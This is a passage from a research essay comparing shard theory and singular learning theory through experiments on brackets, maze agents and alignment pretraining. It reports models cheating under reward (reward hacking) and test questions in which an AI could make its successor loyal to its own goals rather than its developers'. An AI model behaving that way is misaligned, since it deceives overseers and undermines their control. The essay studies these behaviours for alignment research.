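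Their second experiment is stronger evidence, because the answer was harder to guess. They trained transformers to say whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested, such as "())(". A network can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which method a network uses. It is near 1 if the network checks nesting, and so rejects them, and near 0 if it only counts, and so accepts them.

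Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of trained networks' LLCs to 1,024 training strings, and looked for strings that affected the two algorithms very differently. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them should make the nesting algorithm more complex.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and tend to have closing brackets early. Adding them should make the counting algorithm more complex.

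Both algorithms reject all of these strings, so the new examples give the network no evidence about which rule is right, unlike the swapped bins that would have corrected the delivery robot. For each modified dataset, Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
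| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the predicted direction. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is impressive because the theory predicted how networks would treat strings that the training data never contained.

The predicted mechanism held in only one of the two cases. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset. As intended, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and barely changed that of the others. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of networks that count, but they lowered it for every network, especially those that check nesting. The LLC gap between the two kinds of network still moved in the predicted direction, so the prediction about behaviour came true, but for a different reason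 than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the posterior. When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula gives odds of n^Δλ between them. With 200,000 training examples, an LLC gap of 1 means odds of 200,000 to 1, and a two-to-one split requires a gap of about 0.06. Yet training on the original data produced a mixture of both algorithms, depending on the random start and the order of the data. The smaller terms in the free energy might balance the LLC gap, or the effective number of examples might be much lower than 200,000. Otherwise, SGD doesn't choose between the algorithms in proportion to their posterior probability. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, and their results support its prediction about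 the direction of the shift.

A shard theorist could explain the result without using a posterior. Early in training, a network that is starting to check nesting probably does so crudely, accepting strings that look fine until the last two brackets. Training on each "almost nested" string weakens this crude check, while counting brackets classifies the string correctly immediately. This explanation is plausible, but nobody offered it in advance, and it doesn't include a procedure for finding the strings.

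*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites a follow-up on using susceptibilities to remove biases from reward models, the networks that score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. This application is much closer to the problem of aligning a model's values than the work on brackets is, because a biased reward model reinforces the wrong behaviour during training.

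### Documents about well-behaved AI

Before language models are trained to be assistants, they learn from a lot of text about AI, including stories about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how the models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they filtered most of it out. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

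They tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
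|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the models hadn't just memorised answers to particular situations. But these questions had the same format as the covered questions and similar themes, and there was an average of 2,815 documents about aligned AI for each covered question. Fictional stories about admirable AI systems were much less effective. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because each run was expensive, though they averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt.

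These first results may reflect the model's predictions rather than its values. Before any assistant training, a language model that reads "You are an AI assistant" predicts what such an assistant would do, and the documents changed that prediction.

The results after further training are more relevant. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same 2.15 million conversations, then trained them on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25 but was still large.

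OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents between pretraining and reasoning training. The reasoning training used reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the documents still had the expected effect, but it was smaller. On most tests that used realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about aligned AI did about as well as the one trained on documents about misaligned AI. On tests in which the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained without such documents.

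### What the theories would have said beforehand

Neither programme published a prediction for the study, so the predictions here are reconstructed from the theories' assumptions. Tice and colleagues do say, however, that an essay by Turner on self-fulfilling misalignment strongly influenced their work.

In shard theory, values come from reward rather than prediction, so a strict shard theorist would have expected the documents to change the model's beliefs about AI systems without directly giving it values. The documents could still affect its later values by changing which behaviours it tries once it starts receiving rewards.

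Suppose two motives lead to equally good answers and earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. If each option has its own logit, the average policy-gradient update to a motive's logit is proportional to

π × (1 − average reward)

where π is the probability of acting on that motive. If the model acts on an honest motive 40% of the time and on a desire for high scores 10% of the time, the honest motive's logit grows four times as fast. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a follow-up from the research group that ran the pretraining study, describes such effects as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. So a shard theorist could reasonably have predicted that good early dispositions would last, at least when later training rewards them. OpenAI's reasoning training rewarded correct maths and code, which may have given the model little reason to keep them.

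It is harder to explain why, after the assistant training, the model that had read about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. OpenAI also found some tests on which the misaligned documents led to better behaviour than the aligned ones. One suggestion is that training can more easily remove bad behaviour from a model that has a clear idea of it. Shard theory is consistent with this, since training can more easily weaken a computation that is already active, but it would also have been consistent with the opposite result.

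Singular learning theory predicts that documents at the end of training should have no more influence than the same documents spread throughout, because an exact posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. But Tice and colleagues found that in models without assistant training, 500 million tokens of documents added late had a larger effect than about 5.5 billion tokens spread through the whole run. After assistant training, models given the early documents made slightly fewer misaligned choices than models given documents at the very end (13.2% against 15.2%), though this took ten times as much text.

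In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give the theories a more precise case to explain. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices for which both motives led to the same choice of crew. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%.

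The 164 examples had such a large effect partly because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. Singular learning theory can allow for this. Suppose a charter-following model gives each of the 164 answers a probability of 5%. This adds about 3 to the loss on each answer, or 490 in total. A model that describes the charter correctly but picks the cheapest crew avoids this extra loss. With n at 190 million, log n is about 19, so the posterior favours the second model unless its LLC is higher by more than about 26. Nobody has measured those LLCs, so the theory did not predict the reversal.

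Shard theory accounts for another detail better. After the reversal, the model still knew the charter and said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit. We would expect this if talking about the charter and assigning crews are different contexts with different influences. The model also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. This resembles two shards competing, although a single computation that weighs both considerations would produce the same behavior.

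Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on cases where both motives earned the same reward. Without written reasoning, the model that had learned the charter was only 8 points more likely to follow it than a control model, and both preferred the cheapest crew. Picking the lowest price is simpler than applying a charter with seven clauses, so this result fits the preference for simple solutions that singular learning theory predicts. It fits the rich-get-richer account only if the model already leaned towards the cheapest crew when the rewards began. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

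## Which theory makes predictions that could fail

Neither programme forecast how documents about AI would affect a model, though both could explain much of the result afterwards. Such explanations are weak evidence, because a flexible theory can explain almost anything once the result is in. A prediction is better evidence if it meets three standards:

1. Someone stated it before seeing the result.
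2. It was precise enough to be wrong.
3. The other theory would not have made it.

The last standard matters because a successful prediction multiplies the odds of one theory over another by the ratio of the probabilities they implied for the result. If one theory implied a 90% chance, success multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.1 when the other implied 80%, and by 9 when the other implied 10%. If the other theory makes no prediction, the fair comparison is with the probability an informed outsider would have given the result.

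### Forecasts about the maze mouse

Shard theory's best record of forecasts concerns the maze mouse, which was drawn to both the cheese and the corner. Turner, Mini and the rest of the team each wrote down forecasts during the project and promised to publish them later. Before releasing the results, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, in which he asked readers for their own forecasts and promised to share the findings whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

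One question was whether the network would have a single goal that it plans towards, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder. Mini and colleagues concluded that it has several. Three readers gave a full set of probabilities, which we can score by adding up the squared errors, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

| Forecaster | Single goal | Several goals | Something weirder | Score |
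|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 |
| Reader B | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Reader C | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.37 |
| Equal guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

Two of the three did worse than if they had given each answer equal probability, so the conclusion was not obvious to everyone. But readers also answered a similar question, whether the team would conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner, and everyone who gave a number put this at 60% or more. Even if shard theory implied a 95% chance of that conclusion, a correct prediction would multiply the theory's odds by at most 1.6. Reader C gave 85% to two sub-policies and 80% to a single goal, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

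The question about sub-policies also asked what the researchers would conclude, so they decided who was right. One reader declined to give a probability and wrote "conclude what you want". Another question asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes by editing 0.01% of the activations, which is about three numbers in the layer they edited. They later redirected the mouse by changing one number, but their main measure averaged the moves along each path, so it doesn't show in how many mazes the edit worked.

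Turner later paraphrased two of his own forecasts and said they could be graded informally. He had expected the mouse to go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which it did. He had also expected it to tend to go to the top right and look for cheese once there. This forecast fits the results less well, because the mouse often went to cheese outside that region.

His riskiest forecast was that the mouse would be more attracted to cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance is the same. He proposed testing this before the project began. The team based the forecast on shard theory. It could easily have failed, and it did in four of the 13 networks. But readers could also make the forecast without shard theory. One gave it a 70% chance of being right. Another expected straight-line distance to matter instead of walking distance, partly because of how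 image-processing networks work, though this reader had already talked to the team about its results.

### Does asking a good question count?

Turner also claimed some credit for predicting the result of the coding experiment, in which perfect feedback increased cheating. Critics replied that people had been discussing since before 2022 how models can earn high reward for the wrong reasons. They also thought that many researchers, given a description of the experiment, would have put a reasonable probability on the right answer. One defender argued that, in making a prediction, thinking of a hypothesis is usually harder than judging how likely it is, so Turner deserved most of the credit for thinking of this one.

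Turner deserves that credit for a useful way of thinking, but its usefulness isn't evidence that the theory is true. Joseph Priestley, for example, produced oxygen while believing in phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. The cheating went up in some models and down in others. To test shard theory, someone would have had to predict beforehand how much it would change and in which models.

Turner made a more precise forecast about steering. Early in the maze project, he gave 60% to the claim that simple vector edits, like subtracting the "cheese vector", could quickly change a language model's values without further training. He lowered this to 35% and then raised it to 65% as results came in. Later work on steering language models supported the claim. This forecast does well on the first two standards, but it is a weak test of shard theory because such edits should work on any network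 that represents concepts as directions in its activations, whether or not it has shards.

### Direction and timing

Elliott and colleagues made two qualitative predictions about reinforcement learning: regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Both came true on the open grid. The sudden drops are weak evidence, because researchers had already seen agents learn in stages. The LLC prediction is more specific, and a flat or falling LLC would have contradicted it. But a shard theorist would probably also expect the LLC to rise, because a mouse that adds a pull towards cheese to a pull towards the corner needs more of its weights to have the right values.

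Singular learning theory also predicts quantitatively when the switch happens, which shard theory can't do. In the polygon network, the posterior switched close to the predicted 600 examples. The timing hasn't been properly tested for SGD, because nobody knows how to convert training steps into n, the number of examples in the theory. Elliott and colleagues suggest counting every episode the learner has seen, but they leave the exact relationship open. With this count, the predicted switch to the final policy on their grid comes thousands of times too early.

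A prediction about relative timing would avoid this problem. Suppose that n grows in proportion to training steps, at some unknown rate. On the grid, the rule put the switch to the final policy at about n = 4,600. If a change to the task halved the regret gap and left the LLC gap unchanged, the rule would put the switch at about n = 10,100. The switch should therefore come after about 2.2 times as many training steps, whatever the rate.

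The existing runs give a rough test of this idea, with mixed results. Lowering γ penalizes slow routes more heavily, so it should make the mouse leave its first stage, in which it moves up or left at random, sooner, and it did. Raising α, the chance that the cheese is placed at random, should also have sped up the mouse's progress, but it delayed the middle stage instead. Unless the LLC gap also grew with α, this result counts against the timing prediction.

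### Applying the standards

The table applies the three standards to the main predictions.

| Prediction | Stated beforehand | Precise enough to be wrong | Not made by the other theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory: the mouse has several goals that depend on context | Yes. Turner says he forecast this, and he asked readers about it before the results came out. | Weakly. The team decided what counted as a goal. | Yes, but only because singular learning theory doesn't count goals. Many readers expected at least two. |
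| Shard theory: straight-line distance to the cheese matters as well as walking distance | Yes. Turner proposed the test before the project. | Yes. The effect could have been absent or reversed, as it was in four networks. | Yes. The free energy formula has no term for how near something looks. |
| Shard theory: perfect feedback can still teach cheating | Partly. Turner suggested the question but not the specific result. | Partly. Cheating could have fallen, but nobody forecast by how much it would rise. | Yes, though anyone who focused on the visible reasoning could have made it. |
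| Singular learning theory: the LLC rises when regret drops | Yes. The theory and earlier work on the polygon network both suggested it. | Yes. The LLC could have stayed flat or fallen. | Doubtful. Adding shards should also make a network more complex. |
| Singular learning theory: the posterior switches at a calculated number of examples | Yes. The formula gives the number without any sampling. | Yes. The prediction was 600, and the switch came between 600 and 700. | Yes. Shard theory doesn't describe posteriors. |
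| Singular learning theory: SGD switches at a calculated time | No. Nobody has committed to a time. | Not until someone specifies how n grows during training. | Yes. Shard theory gives no times. |
| Singular learning theory: chosen strings push a network towards one bracket algorithm | Yes. Wang and Murfet chose the strings for this purpose. | Yes. The networks could have moved the other way. | Yes. A shard theorist could explain the result afterwards but had no method for choosing the strings. |

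Singular learning theory has the better record. Its two clearest successes, the polygon switch and the brackets, meet all three standards. But the polygon result is about a posterior rather than a trained network, and the bracket networks have nothing we would call a value. Shard theory's only prediction that clearly meets all three standards is about what attracts an agent. This is much closer to the question of values, but the evidence for the prediction is weak.

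### How each theory could survive a failure

A shard theorist can respond to a failed prediction by proposing a different set of shards. Turner's team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal. They first treated the cases where the mouse settled somewhere else as exceptions, and later concluded that it had more than two shards. They may have been right, but if the number of shards has no limit, a theorist could propose one for every maze, and no behaviour would count against the theory.

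The same problem affects claims about where shards are. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the agent did not develop a specialised channel for each target. A shard theorist could reasonably reply that a shard can be part of a shared map, but then it is less clear what the cheese channels in the original network were evidence for. Fabien Roger's objection that shards may add no predictions applies here too.

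Shard theorists can also question the statistics. Turner's team expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the fork was far from the top right corner, because such forks are less like the places where it had earned reward. Their first analysis found the opposite. They said they were confused by this, and later attributed it to correlated variables, because the sign of the effect often flipped when they changed which variables they included. This explanation is probably correct, but the team would have had less reason to look for a statistical fault if the result had matched their prediction.

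As a partial remedy, one reader of TurnTrout suggested that forecasters write down what they expect both if their assumptions hold and if they don't. Otherwise, someone whose forecast fails can easily explain the error away and keep the assumptions.

Another reader offered to bet that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of new mazes. Turner said that this would somewhat surprise him and that more than 99% would surprise him a lot. But he added that neither outcome would count much for or against shard theory as applied to language models. If so, the theory's successes in the maze should hardly count as evidence that it holds for language models.

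A better protection would be to agree on a fixed procedure for finding shards before the experiment. *Exploring shard-like behavior* used the same maze network to work towards a mechanistic definition of shards, focusing on whether context activates them. With such a definition, researchers could count the network's shards using one set of mazes and test that count on another.

Singular learning theorists can instead blame a failed prediction on errors in estimating the LLC, on the prior, or on the gap between SGD and the posterior. We can calculate how much each of these would explain on the grid. Moving both LLC estimates by one standard deviation changes the predicted switch from 4,600 episodes to anywhere between 1,400 and 8,200. So ordinary estimation error can explain a prediction that is off by a factor of two or three, but not one that is off by a factor of thousands.

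Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay or remove a switch. But if n were the 9.5 million episodes that the mouse needed just to reach the middle stage, the corner policy's extra regret would add about 3.5 million to its free energy, while its lower complexity would subtract only about 3,300. The prior would have to offset nearly all of that increase, which isn't credible. The only explanation that could account for a gap this large is that SGD doesn't match a posterior in which n is the number of episodes.

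That excuse doesn't apply when the learning is Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory already fails in some Bayesian cases, because its predictions for the estimated LLC are wrong by more than a constant factor. One example is grokking on clock-face addition, where mean field theory, a rival approach, gives exact predictions that experiments confirmed. If this criticism is right, it is more serious than the mismatch on the grid, because it concerns the kind of learning the theory was built to describe.

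The three experiments proposed below are designed to distinguish between the theories and leave less room for these excuses. For each one, researchers from both programmes should publish their numerical predictions before training starts.

### Proposal: the same episodes in different orders

Experimenters would record a fixed set of 100,000 episodes in mazes without loops, half with the cheese in the top right corner and half with it elsewhere. They would train some mice on the corner episodes first, some on the others first, and some on a random mixture. All the mice would then make many shuffled passes through the whole set, so that no group benefits from having seen one kind of episode last.

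If the policy used to record the episodes picked each move at random from four directions, a direct ten-step route would get an importance weight of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, and a few episodes would dominate the training. A better policy would choose the cheese or the corner as its destination at the start of each episode and make a random move 10% of the time, which would reduce the largest weight for the same route to about 4.4.

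The main measurement is how often each mouse goes to the corner in new mazes, both with the cheese elsewhere and with no cheese. If mice with different random starts typically differ by ten percentage points, then with 20 mice per order, the difference between two orders would have a standard error of about three points, so a ten-point effect would be easy to see.

The order of episodes has no effect on an exact posterior, so if SGD behaves like one, any difference between the groups should fade during the shuffled training. Shard theorists would expect mice that started with corner episodes to keep a stronger pull towards the corner, but they would have to say how much stronger. They should also expect a larger effect if the mice collect their own episodes, so the experiment needs some groups that do.

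If training order made no difference even to mice that collect their own episodes, that would count against shard theory. Singular learning theory would have a problem if a group stayed at a higher regret, or at the same regret with a much higher LLC, however long the shuffled training lasted. A lasting difference between solutions with equal regret and equal LLC wouldn't count against it, because the formula favours neither.

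### Proposal: the same rewarded actions from different computations

The coding experiment couldn't show whether reward strengthens the hidden computation behind an action. To test this directly, experimenters could prepare two groups of networks, one that navigates using the cheese and one that navigates using the corner. They would adjust both groups until their action probabilities nearly matched in mazes where the cheese is in the corner, then train both on the same recorded episodes from such mazes, with the same rewards. Before and after this training, they would measure how often each group goes to the cheese in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

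Shard theory predicts that the groups will diverge, because reward strengthens whichever computation already drives the choice. Whether gradient descent works this way depends on the network. Suppose the robot with the two bins starts with a pull of 0.04 towards blue and 0.01 towards the left. In the original robot, each reward raises both pulls by the same amount, so the gap stays at 0.03. If the network instead computes the pulls as u² and v², starting with u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, each step multiplies u and v by the same factor. When both weights have grown tenfold, the pulls are 4 and 1, and the gap is 3. Deep networks also multiply weights together, so shard theorists have some reason to expect the groups to diverge.

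A posterior doesn't depend on the starting weights. If SGD behaves like one, both groups should move towards the rule with the lower LLC and become more alike. The experimenters would first have to measure the LLCs of both rules and choose a task where they clearly differ, because the theory makes no prediction if the LLCs are equal. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating LLCs for individual layers, which might reveal the part of each network that the rewards had changed.

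Shard theory's central claim about reward would look wrong if the groups became more alike, or if reward strengthened the unused rule as much as the active one. The posterior would predict poorly what SGD learns if the groups grew apart and stayed apart even though one rule had the same regret as the other and a much lower LLC.

### Proposal: the same history with different complexity

Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment changed the complexity of two algorithms by changing the training data. A cleaner test would give every network the same history of rewards. The experimenters would start with networks in which a cheese rule and a corner rule contribute equally to every move. In half the networks, the cheese rule would need many precise weights and the corner rule few, and in the other half the reverse.

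They could do this by giving the network one of the two locations, the cheese's or the corner's, in a code that it has to translate. They would train the translator beforehand, so that both locations were equally available from the first episode, but let its weights keep changing afterwards. They would also check that a single reward changes the pull toward the cheese and the pull toward the corner by the same amount, because otherwise a shard theorist could attribute any difference to unequal credit assignment. All the networks would then train on the same episodes in the same order, with the cheese always in the corner, so that going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward.

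If n is effectively 1,000 and both rules earn the same reward, an LLC gap of 0.5 gives posterior odds of about 32 to 1, and a gap of 2 gives odds of a million to 1. Singular learning theory therefore predicts that the two halves will drift in opposite directions, each towards its simpler rule. Shard theory predicts that two pulls with equal strength and equal histories will stay about equally strong. The experimenters would measure this by moving the cheese and recording where each mouse goes.

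A clear drift towards the simpler rule in both halves would count against shard theory, because the rewards and the actions were the same. If there were no drift, singular learning theorists could still argue that SGD hadn't followed the posterior. To check this, the experimenters should also sample the posterior directly in a version of the experiment small enough to allow it. If the posterior favoured the simpler rule but SGD didn't, the assumed link between SGD and the posterior would be wrong. If neither did, the error would be in the LLC estimates or in applying the formula at that number of examples.
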